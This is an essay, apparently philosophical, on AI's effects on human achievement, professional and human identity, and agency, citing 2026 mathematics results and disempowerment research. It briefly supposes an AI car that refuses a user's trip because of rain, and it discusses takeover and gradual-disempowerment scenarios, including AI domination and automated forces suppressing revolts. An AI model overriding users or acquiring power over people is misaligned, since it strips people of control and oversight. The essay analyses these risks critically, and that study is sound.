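This can happen to people who keep their jobs. Suppose the hospital still employs the nurse, but software decides which patient she should see next, what she should check and when she should call a doctor. Her patients do better and she is as busy as ever, but she no longer makes the judgements, and anyone who could follow the instructions would get the same results. Danaher and Nyholm call this order-following, and contrast it with jobs in which people make the plans and machines carry them out. Nyholm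 and Rüther mention a more hopeful analysis by Jilles Smids and colleagues, who think learning to work with AI could give people new skills and new grounds for self-respect. The nurse's case supports the claim that some achievement gaps will appear, but not the much stronger claim that people will have fewer chances to achieve things overall, a distinction Scripter draws in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*.

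Danaher and Nyholm begin their article with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. He lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player was no longer at the top. But his case doesn't fit their account very well. They say that his victories had little objective value to begin with, and deserved praise for the excellence they showed. Winning another championship in 2020 would have taken the same skill and effort, so by their standards it would have been just as great an achievement. He had lost the belief that he could be the best, but other players manage without it. As Lederman points out, chess has never been more popular, although computers have been beating world champions since 1997.

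If people can achieve something in a game whose result has no wider value, then perhaps they don't need useful work to have achievements. Bostrom's golfer and Danaher's answer to his own paradox both depend on an account of games by the philosopher Bernard Suits. According to Suits, a game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it. The players accept these rules willingly, so playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits argued that people in a perfect technological utopia would do nothing but play games.

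Danaher adds a condition he calls triviality, which means that a game serves no higher purpose and the players know it. The condition is meant to exclude religion and consumerism, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari treats as games in which people score points, because believers don't think they are playing. The skills, friendships and disappointments people find in a game can still be real, and Danaher thinks a life of games would suit a craftsperson's attitude of caring about doing something well for its own sake. A joiner who has to make a living may need to use cheaper wood and finish a table by Friday. If he made tables only because he enjoyed it, he could take as long as he liked.

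Danaher accepts that games are trivial and doesn't claim they are useful, so his proposal works only if useless activities can matter. He cites the craftsperson as his reason for thinking they can. One of Lederman's readers objected that most people could never find real meaning in aims that don't go beyond games, and that only academics would imagine otherwise. Lederman replied that academics may be unusually bad at finding meaning this way because they love their jobs. He isn't a particularly good rock climber, but he regards climbing as part of who he is.

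Danaher begins with the *hikikomori*, the Japanese recluses whose numbers Ziesche and Yampolskiy would treat as a sign of ikigai risk. He agrees that they may be a symptom of something wrong, which he traces to the burdens of work, and he doesn't want to make light of what many consider a serious mental health condition. But he also sees their withdrawal from economic life as a possible route to a better life, so he would not necessarily see a rise in their numbers as bad news.

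### Discovery and service

Lederman has had regular fits of dread about automation since the release of ChatGPT, and in his essay he tries to find out whether they are justified. He starts with discovery, which is scarce in a way that games are not. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, so when Robert Falcon Scott got there a month later, he could no longer be the first. If AI systems find all the theorems worth finding, future mathematicians will be in Scott's position. Someone who thinks discovery is valuable in itself can conclude that humanity will have lost something irreplaceable.

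Lederman disagrees, based on a thought experiment about Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years before him. We wouldn't think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, including the discoverer's joy and the understanding itself.

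This seems right about Fleming, but it is less comforting for researchers once AI has automated their work. Fleming's patients couldn't get the alien's penicillin, whereas patients in an automated world could get whatever the AI found. A chemist who works out for herself how to make an antibiotic that an AI system discovered last year will have the joy and the understanding, but she won't cure anybody. So even if Lederman is right that being first doesn't matter, the chemist has still lost a way of helping people.

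Lederman next considers service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks it is good in itself as well as for its results. He finds the idea in *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about robots, in which an engineer tells the factory's manager that there was "something good in service". If machines met all these needs, Lederman says, everyone should agree that humanity would have lost something of value. He denies only that this would be a loss on balance, one that nothing else could make up for.

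His reasons are partly the same as Danaher's. Pessimists forget how bad most work is, and he gives the example of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post praising "lying flat" appealed to overworked young people in China. He also thinks it is somewhat narcissistic to regret the end of disease and need because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. The nurse would surely not bring strokes back in order to have patients again. But that shows only that her patients have gained more than she has lost. She may still be worse off than before, and recognizing this would not make her narcissistic.

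Lederman argues that his dread could be reasonable even if the future is better, because people can grieve for something and still be right to think that, on balance, it is good that it has gone. His example is Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Each village has its own dialect words for the ways of preparing chestnuts, which people there once depended on for food. The young no longer speak the dialect, and some of them buy their chestnuts in a shop. He thinks people can reasonably grieve this loss. Yet even the old don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal.

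The comparison supports his point about grief better than his prediction. Young people who leave the valley can find other work that somebody needs done, but in a fully automated world there would be no such work. We also know what the people of Val Camonica think of the change because they have lived through it, but nobody has lived in a world without needed work.

Lederman expects other goods to more than make up for the loss. People would still have their families and friends, and they could also enjoy magnificent new art, travel to Mars, and take up projects of the kind Suits described. They could come to understand important truths, even if a machine had understood them first. They would also have what he calls self-fashioning, the work of making oneself into a particular person, which he says no machine can take away. In Bostrom's world, however, people could edit their characters directly,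 which would put even self-fashioning in doubt. Lederman also has no way to measure the gains against the loss, so his verdict, like Bostrom's, is a judgement that a reasonable person could reject.

He ends the essay by saying that future people may well live better than we do, but that he doesn't know if he could adapt, because his upbringing taught him that the prize goes to whoever gets there first. He also fears he wouldn't understand the machines' great projects well enough to feel part of them. He told one reader he had wanted to show that many people's dislike of this utopia comes from personal grief, rather than from a well-founded belief that life in it would be worse. If so, the loss would mainly affect people who had already built their lives around work, and would be a problem of transition, as Keynes thought. Another reader, who had been retired for more than four years, reported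 no grief. He watched films, played video games, didn't look for meaning in his life, and was happy.

### How capable AI would have to be

The claim that nothing anyone does will matter could be true only if technology became advanced enough to make study, exercise and parenting redundant as well as paid work. Cuthbertson describes that future as years or even millennia away. Even then, the claim would probably be false, because machines could not take over activities that are valuable only when a particular person does them.

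A more modest claim is that people would lose the good of being useful to others. This holds on any theory that values what a person contributes, and Lederman accepts it. The loss would require machines that can do almost everything people need, including physical work, at a price everyone can afford. A program that diagnoses strokes is not enough, because the patients still need someone to wash them and help them out of bed. If such machines arrived, the loss could affect most of the world's adults. Whether it would ruin their lives or only make them somewhat worse depends on how much friendship, art and games can make up for it, which neither side has settled.

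Achievement gaps can arise with much less automation. Software only has to take over the parts of a job that require judgement, and this can happen in one occupation without happening in others. This version of the argument is therefore far from showing a catastrophe, because it applies to particular jobs, and people who can no longer achieve much at work may be able to do so elsewhere. They might still be worse off than if the job had disappeared, because they would have to keep doing it for the money and would have less time for anything they could be proud of.

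The least demanding version is about how people feel. Lee Sedol lost his reason to play because of a program that could only play Go, and on a subjective theory of meaning his loss was real even if his later victories would have been as impressive as his earlier ones. If billions of people reacted to AI as he did, they could lose their sense of purpose long before machines did all the useful work. But the chess players also learned that machines could beat them, and they kept playing. Which reaction will be more common depends on people's psychology and can't be predicted from a theory of meaning.

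## Identity when machines share abilities thought to be human

People who warn that AI threatens human identity can mean three different things. The first is the loss of a professional self. A translator whose clients have switched to software, for example, may no longer know what to answer when someone asks what she does. The second is the loss of a sense of human distinctiveness, the feeling that people are special because only they can reason, write or compose. The third is a machine self-image, in which people come to think of themselves and each other as machines, and perhaps as inferior ones. The translator could lose her profession without thinking about what sets humans apart, while a farmer whose work hasn't changed could read about AI and decide that humans aren't so special, without being troubled by it.

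### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians had good reason to fear for their professional identity in 2026. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released 722 papers by an unreleased model. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, put the number of findings at more than 350. Some of the papers later needed correcting or withdrawing. Reports differ on how much of the work a computer had checked. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites a count of only 127 papers with checkable code, while Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) gives about 300 verified proofs.

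On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, but he said Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields medallist James Maynard was thrilled but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

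Kirwin Hampshire's essay *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, posted online in late July, came before most of this. Hampshire, who was at the very start of his career, wrote that he was in "a profound spiritual crisis" and had been screaming internally for days. He had heard colleagues console themselves that even if AI proved better theorems, mathematicians could still judge, explain, teach and enjoy them, and write their own proofs for fun. He argued that nobody would pay for this, because universities expect teaching and conferences to result in theorems, and that even if somebody did pay, the main thing would be lost, because for him discovering new mathematics is a way of encountering the divine.

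Hampshire asks the reader to imagine a librarian who can read an author's mind. The moment the author begins a story, the librarian finishes it in a million ways and publishes the best. Hampshire thinks the author would go on writing, but he can't see why anyone would put a person through it. Studying old mathematics can be sublime too, but he thinks this is because the student is retracing a path that another human discovered.

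Much of this is about purpose rather than identity. Hampshire fears losing an activity he finds sacred, and he might mind just as much if he had done it only as a hobby. He also fears for human distinctiveness, because he thinks human discovery in his subject is about to end. He adds that he is describing how a worst case would feel, not predicting one.

Other mathematicians reacted differently. A senior colleague replied under the essay that chess had survived the same thing, and that the lone genius had always belonged on the cover of a history book. The colleague admitted that older mathematicians were lost too, but in much more comfortable positions. Abhishek Saha, quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, did weeks of routine work in a day with an AI model and felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra. His professional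 identity changed too, and he seems to like it. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers was glad when AI solved two problems he had been working on, but didn't enjoy the experience. He worries more that the mathematical literature will grow enormously while no human community really understands it.

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes himself as angry, in mourning and excited. He finds AI a fantastic tool at his stage of career and has used it to prove theorems and understand ideas that interest him. His colleague Josephine Yu told him that doing research had always felt like a conversation with people going back thousands of years, and that machines would now do most of the talking. She also said she wouldn't buy an album of AI-generated songs, even from her favourite band.

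Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the profession's main congress in July, many of whom were optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected mathematicians to supply new theories and keep revising what counted as a technical detail, while AI filled in those details. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same prize that week, expected AI to become better "very shortly" than professional mathematicians at what they now do, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

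The mood after the October release was darker. Daily Maverick describes a blog that has collected well over a hundred testimonies. Alain Valette wrote that the release had wiped away the questions that had guided him through a 46-year career. Tasmin Chu, who is early in hers, grieved more for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favourite problem than for its answer.

A single testimony such as Hampshire's can show that a loss of this kind is possible, what it consists of, and that some mathematicians worry about more than their salaries. It can't show how many others feel the same. Even a hundred testimonies on a blog couldn't, because people who feel bereaved are more likely to write one than people who were less affected. Hampshire's testimony also can't show how long the feeling lasts, since he was writing within about a week of the news that upset him. Comparing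 July with October doesn't show that mathematicians despaired as AI improved, because the reporter and the blog heard from different people, whom they had found in different ways.

Mathematicians are also unusual workers, since few people have mystical experiences in their jobs. Testimony as vivid as Hampshire's is easy to use for other purposes. The Blaze (2026) cited it to support the view that people's gifts do them little good unless they serve Christ, which a mathematician's distress could hardly establish.

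Many mathematicians are now trying to base their professional identity on understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports on a letter in which 25 leading mathematicians call solving problems only a proxy for insight. In Mint's *Zero-sum game?*, Benjamin Collas goes further and describes published proofs as the "residue" of the real product, which was always shared knowledge. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience welcomes the shift and thinks the profession had spent a century giving proofs more prestige than understanding.

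Basing a mathematician's identity on understanding proofs rather than finding them could be wise, or it could be a way to rationalize a loss. University hiring will show which it is. Baker points out that hiring committees have relied heavily on where candidates published. If departments start hiring people who are good at explaining machine proofs, young mathematicians will be able to build a professional identity around that work. If they don't, the emphasis on understanding will mostly comfort mathematicians who already have tenure.

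### Redefining what is human

Mathematicians have responded to machines before by redefining their terms. Understanding AI quotes a 2014 book in which Jordan Ellenberg predicted that if computers took over much of what his colleagues called research, mathematicians would reclassify that work as "computation". People seem to redefine the word "human" in a similar way.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin reported five studies with a total of 5,111 participants. They began by sorting human attributes into those that people thought AI could share, such as using logic or language, and those that seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. In the main test, which Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, half of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone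 then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

Reading a single article changed people's idea of humanity. But the participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasted, and a rating of what is essential to being human doesn't measure distress. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI's advances or keep finding new ways to distinguish themselves from machines. Research by Adam Waytz, summarised in Esade's *The invisible shift*, found a similar response among graduating science and engineering students, who had more at stake. Those who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to stress their creativity on their résumés.

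In some ways this is a healthy adjustment. Morality and relationships are at least as good a basis for a sense of humanity as logic, and a definition based on logic never fit babies or people with severe dementia. Someone who reads about AI and decides to spend more time with her friends has lost little, if anything.

The list of distinctive attributes, however, depends on what machines can't yet do. Waytz's students may have thought creativity would remain distinctively human, but Baker expects AI to be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians fairly soon. A person who values kindness because machines can't be kind will have to find something else to value once a machine seems kind, while a person who values it because it is good to be kind won't. Redefinition is therefore an adjustment if people come to care about these attributes for their own sake, but it only postpones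 the loss if they value them because machines lack them. Ratings of how essential an attribute is don't show which reason people have for valuing it.

Some of the distress is wounded pride. *Maths et IA*, an article in the French magazine Revue21, attributes part of the mathematicians' anxiety to what Anders called Promethean shame, because people have always associated mathematics with human genius, though it adds that ego doesn't explain all of the protest. Most people have less pride to lose here, since they were never going to prove a famous theorem and have always lived among others who are better at mathematics. They may still like the idea that humans are the most intelligent beings around, but perhaps in much the same way as they like their country to win at football.

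### Seeing people as machines

The way people talk about AI could encourage them to see themselves as machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". She argues that calling a system superhuman because it solves problems faster overlooks the fact that there is more to being human than solving problems. In her view, AI systems lack the most basic features of a human mind, because they have no consciousness and feel no pain, joy or love. She argues that the word obscures what people care about in being human and encourages them to value their own agency less. At a conference in 2023, she put this to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning who warns about losing control of superhuman AI. She shares his concern about unreliable systems in defence and infrastructure, but thinks he could express it without the word.

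The word "superhuman" can mislead, though many people use it narrowly. People don't feel less human when they hear that a crane has superhuman strength. Intelligence may be different, because people identify with their minds more than with their muscles, but psychologists would need to test whether the word has the effect Vallor fears. In Santoro and Monin's study, reading about AI's advances had participants put more weight on personality and morality, which is the opposite of that effect and roughly what Vallor wants people to remember.

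Other evidence supports her view. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that people credit machines with a humanlike mind when the machines have social and emotional abilities. Machines and humans then seem more alike, which changes how people see actual humans, particularly employees. People may then treat human beings more like machines that deserve less care and respect, as LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* explains. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since reading about what AI can do is different from meeting a machine that seems to have feelings. If so, a friendly chatbot may do more than any talk of superhuman intelligence to make people see themselves as machines. But Kim and McGill studied how people see others, and someone can be rude to a call-centre worker without thinking of themselves as a machine.

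People might even welcome such a self-image. According to *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), AI now seems to relieve people of the burden of working out what it means to be human, as religion traditionally did by offering fixed notions of human nature. Tonelli (2026), in *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning*, has a related worry that people will adapt themselves to function like machines. One of her examples is the ghostbot, a program meant to help people through grief. She fears that it treats grief only as suffering to relieve, when grief may also help a person grow.

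Eisikovits (2023), in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, is more concerned with what people stop doing. He calls the danger existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that AI can change how people view themselves and weaken abilities they consider essential to being human. People who let software decide whom to hire or what to watch get worse at judging for themselves. Recommendation engines make people less likely to discover a place or a friend by chance. If chatbots end writing assignments, universities lose a way of teaching students to think.

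Eisikovits's choice of word invites confusion with existential risk. He expects humanity to survive these losses with an impoverished way of life, and he doesn't argue that the impoverishment would be permanent, so he isn't describing an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. He also dismisses the apocalyptic scenarios because AI only carries out specific tasks, which was a better reason in 2023 than it is now. His point about judgement doesn't depend on that reason. If people do lose the ability to make judgements, they will be right to think less of themselves, and persuading them to think better of themselves won't restore the ability.

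The Catholic Church teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on skills or achievements. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, sets out this position and warns that comparing human and artificial intelligence too closely can lead people to value each other for the work they do. Soon after his election that May, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and the new pope thought AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

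On this view, a machine that proves theorems doesn't reduce anyone's worth. A Catholic mathematician could fully accept this and still grieve as Valette does, because he has lost something other than his worth. The doctrine also rests on a belief in God that many people don't share. But plenty of them think that someone with a severe intellectual disability matters as much as a Fields medallist, which already gives them a reason not to rank people by what they can do.

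### Copernicus and Darwin

History gives some reason to doubt that sharing abilities with machines is a very serious threat to human identity. In the sixteenth century Copernicus argued that the earth was not the centre of the universe, and in the nineteenth Darwin argued that humans and apes had a common ancestor. Both ideas upset people who thought humanity held a special place in creation, but most people who accept them today do not feel humiliated by them.

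One reply is that Copernicus and Darwin changed what people believed but left their work and skills alone. A baker who read *On the Origin of Species* in 1860 could go on baking, and biologists had more to do than before. AI can change people's beliefs about themselves and also take over their work. Tristan Humbert, another mathematician in Daily Maverick's account, was applying for jobs at the time of the October release, and he spent the next morning rewriting his research plan.

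That is a good reply about professional identity, but a much weaker one about human distinctiveness. Someone who merely learns that a machine can do mathematics is in the same position as the baker, and will probably get over it. The reply would be stronger if AI took over most people's work, but then losing the work would cause most of the harm.

The history of Darwin's theory is less comforting about people seeing themselves as machines. The worst harm that followed from the theory came from people who misused it to rank human beings and to justify sterilising those they considered unfit. Hurt pride had little to do with this harm, which happened even though humanity's self-respect survived.

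### When a changed identity is a harm

People's identities often change without harm, as when children grow up, emigrants become citizens, or soldiers return to civilian life. Giving up a flattering belief can hurt, but that alone doesn't make the change harmful, since it can leave a person better informed. A change in identity could harm people in two ways. They might lose something they had good reason to value and find nothing comparable to replace it, or they might adopt a new idea of what people are that leads them to treat themselves or others worse.

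Valette has lost something he had good reason to value. It is too soon to say whether he will find anything comparable, and Chu may be the better test, since she has most of her career left to look. A loss like theirs would be catastrophic only if it were severe for hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have never felt about their jobs the way these two feel about mathematics.

Thinking of humans as machines could do harm even if everyone's sense of who they are stays secure. For example, a hospital manager who sees nurses as slow software might cut the time they can spend talking to patients, which would leave both nurses and patients worse off.

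## Agency when people stop making the decisions

The mathematicians who grieved for their subject in 2026 could still vote, go on strike or stand for parliament. If people could no longer do any of these things with real effect, they would have lost their agency. That loss is much closer to the catastrophic risks that AI researchers already recognise, and if it were permanent, it would be one of Sienicki and Sienicki's existential endpoints. In the best-known scenarios, AI systems seize power, but people might also hand it over gradually, usually for good reasons.

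### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and the media serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't antagonise all of them at once, and a newspaper without readers goes out of business. Nobody designed this second safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

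AI would weaken the safeguard by making people unnecessary. If AI systems could do most jobs more cheaply, companies would stop paying people to do them. People without wages would have little to spend, so companies would also have less reason to make what those people want. Managers would hand decisions about hiring and investment to AI too, because they would fear losing customers to a rival with faster software.

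Culture has always depended on people to write the songs and pass on the beliefs. An ideology that killed all its followers would die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any followers. They could also produce culture faster than people can keep up with, or entertainment so compelling that people stop making their own.

Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that could manage without them to a rentier state, which lives off oil or other resources and so has less reason to care what its people want. A ruler with automated forces also wouldn't have to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. The comparison with oil states doesn't make the outcome inevitable, since Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one. But Norway went on needing its people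 as workers, officials and soldiers, so they kept much more leverage than people in a fully automated country would.

Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and favourable publicity, and politicians may then pass laws that encourage more automation. Even a good remedy for one loss can cause another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, people could still buy what they need when wages disappeared. But they would have less power as citizens, because the government would get its revenue from the companies instead of from workers, and people would depend on its goodwill for their income.

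At first, the disempowerment might be only relative, with people getting richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues describe an absolute form, in which people can no longer secure what they need or understand what is happening around them. The researchers think this could become irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

The early steps of this argument are easier to believe than the last one. Workers who can stop production have more bargaining power than workers who can't. But the loss would become irreversible only if people lost their leverage in the economy, culture and the state almost everywhere before they had used it to stop the process.

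In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain how the last step could happen while elections continue. He argues that governments responding to one visible crisis after another lose the analysts who could foresee slower problems. They then rely more on AI, which leaves even fewer people able to question its advice. In his simulation, human capacity passes a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures are weak evidence because Sahoo built the point of no return into the model, and the dispute is about whether real governments have one.

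### People who stop deciding for themselves

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) gives a version of the argument that starts with individuals. AI becomes better than people at making decisions, so people hand over more of them, from what to have for dinner to whom to date. Their judgement then gets worse from lack of practice, which gives them another reason to defer to AI. Eventually they reach a tipping point, after which it makes no sense for anyone to decide anything and institutions no longer want them to. Krook assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests throughout, so solving misalignment would not prevent this.

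He acknowledges that his argument rests on assumptions, and he defends some better than others. As evidence that AI will outperform people, he cites its results in medical and dental exams and the growing length of the tasks it can complete. Progress since then has supported this prediction. But many of the decisions he has in mind, such as whether to move back to one's home town, don't have correct answers the way exam questions do.

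His evidence that people will hand over decisions is mixed. Tinder has tested a system that picks matches so that users don't have to swipe, and students give their assignments to ChatGPT. But in one survey he cites, people were willing to rely on a chatbot for advice about property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, though not about divorce. This may change, but the survey suggests that people who delegate small decisions may still want to make the large ones themselves.

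Krook's argument is weakest on the tipping point. He says it will become "illogical" for people to make their own decisions, because they will only get worse results. That would be true if only results mattered, but he also says that no reward could adequately compensate for losing one's autonomy. Anyone who agrees with him has a logical reason to keep making their own decisions. His prediction therefore depends on most people valuing their autonomy less than he does, or not noticing that they are losing it.

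Krook supports the claim that nothing could compensate for the loss with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy, but Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This shows that the owners were wrong about how slaves felt. It doesn't show that someone who is really content, and could take her decisions back tomorrow, has suffered a loss that nothing could make up for. The claim is also hard to believe for single decisions. Krook cites a study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that. He fears this leads to a car that refuses to take people to their best friend's birthday party because it is raining, and they might feel differently about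 that.

Krook has evidence that people lose skills they stop using, although some of it is self-reported. For the claim that society would turn against human decision-making, he relies mostly on an analogy with conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to run someone's life. But courts do this as a last resort, for people they consider unable to protect their own interests. They don't do it just because someone else would decide better, as a professional might with most people's savings. Conservatorship can also be reversed. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 and regained her freedom because a judge still had the power to return it. Krook concludes that humanity might need a long time to recover its skills, which is a weaker claim than the "irrevocable decline" he begins with.

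### Whether people would put up a fight

In these accounts, people mostly give way without a struggle. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this a serious mistake. He mentions Krook but mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's account of how smaller AI harms could accumulate. He welcomes their interest in politics, culture and the economy, but he thinks they know too little sociology, treat technology as what drives history, and extend current trends forward as if people's attitudes would stay the same.

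He points out that the feedback loops in both accounts only make matters worse, whereas in real societies harm also provokes reactions that limit it. One of several ways he says this could happen is that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whatever its real effects. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will take everyone's job could cause a political upheaval before AI has taken many jobs.

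People also organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička notes that the workers under threat now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He can imagine open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals it has pushed aside.

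Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways under the European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and the United States' hands-off approach. Early choices can then be hard to undo, as when an act of parliament in 1846 settled the width of Britain's railway tracks. These lasting differences make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. Finally, some people, especially those who grow up with AI companions, may become attached to them and defend them. Others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and will push back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

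Jedlička calls what might result a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the supposed moment when AI development accelerates beyond human control. A social singularity would happen when the expectation of that moment changes society enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology exists. People alarmed by a prediction of disempowerment could then prevent it from coming true.

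Someone who defends the gradual scenario can accept that people will resist but question what leverage they would have. Hollywood's writers had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts, whereas a strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that automated security forces could contain a revolt. Mill owners still needed workers in the Luddites' time, and even so, Jedlička admits, the direct effect of the Luddites' protests was often short-lived. His examples show that people fight back, but to answer this objection he would need cases in which they won without bargaining power.

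People could act early, while others still need them, but *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) suggests why they might not. Automation reaches different occupations at different times, so the first victims fight alone while everyone else underestimates the danger to their own work. Many digital artists waited to see what would happen, partly because they kept hearing that AI art was no good. This plausibly explains slow resistance, but it would apply less well if AI threatened accountants, programmers and lawyers in the same year.

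Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. If people in even one large region kept control of their institutions, humanity would still have some influence over its future, and other regions might recover with that region's help. The defender has to argue that the region would eventually lose out to its competitors because slow human decisions would leave it poorer and militarily weaker. That could happen, but democracies have long kept elections and jury trials, which are slow and expensive, and so far have not fallen behind as a result.

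Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could even contribute to disempowerment. People who love their AI companions may vote to give AI more power, and early choices that are hard to undo may be bad. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He gives good reasons to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but the most likely alternative in his account is a conflict that people could lose.

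### Three kinds of disempowerment

Whether they would have lost depends on what counts as disempowerment. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach also has power over his players, but they have agreed to it and it is for their benefit, so he doesn't dominate them.
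- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and finding meaning.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Bales developed these distinctions for scenarios in which AI systems seize power, and he concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, which he considers speculative. That conclusion doesn't directly apply to the gradual scenarios, but the distinctions are still useful there. Kulveit and colleagues mainly describe disenfranchisement, with incapacitation as the worst case. Krook's fear sounds like domination, but if people freely asked his benevolent AI to run their lives, and could change their minds, the AI would be more like the coach. Bales also leaves open how bad each kind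 of disempowerment would be, since that depends partly on whether a cruel dictator or a democracy loses control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, control over other things matters only if it gets people what they want. For example, a farmer with a good harvest who can't cook still goes hungry. People can therefore lose control without AI gaining any, for instance if AI accidentally disrupts the food supply. They could also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

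To stay in control, people would have to meet four conditions. They must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the people and systems that work for them must have goals that fit reasonably well with their own. Control also exists at different levels, so someone can give up the details and keep the important choices.

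This is more practical than asking whether humanity as a whole is in control, because one can check each condition separately. But the conditions may still be hard to meet. If AI systems ran nearly every farm and lorry, people who wanted to be sure of having food would need some way to correct or replace those systems, which is close to controlling them.

### A town council hands over planning

Imagine a town council that hands its planning decisions over to AI in stages. It begins with software that checks whether applications are complete and summarises residents' letters. Planning officers still read the difficult cases, and councillors still debate whether to allow a new supermarket. This stage is harmless because the council can quickly stop using the software if it works badly. It may even give councillors more control, since they have more time to think about where the town should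 grow.

Next, the software writes the recommendations and the councillors vote on them. This is also harmless as long as they sometimes reject one for reasons of their own, and an officer can still write a report without help. But if they approve four hundred in a row without reading them, the vote is only a formality. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a loan officer in this position. He formally approves or refuses the loan, but when a customer complains, he can only say that there is nothing he can do. The councillors can still reject a recommendation, but they may no longer know enough to recognise when they should.

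At the third stage, the council dismisses its planning officers and lets the software decide everything except the largest projects. This is hard to reverse. The officers knew why their predecessors had never allowed building on the meadow by the river, but nobody wrote the reason down. The council would have to recruit and train new people to take the decisions back, and perhaps put up with years of slow and clumsy planning. If every other town has done the same, there will be no experienced officers to hire. Even so, the council still has the right to change its mind, and retired officers could teach the new ones.

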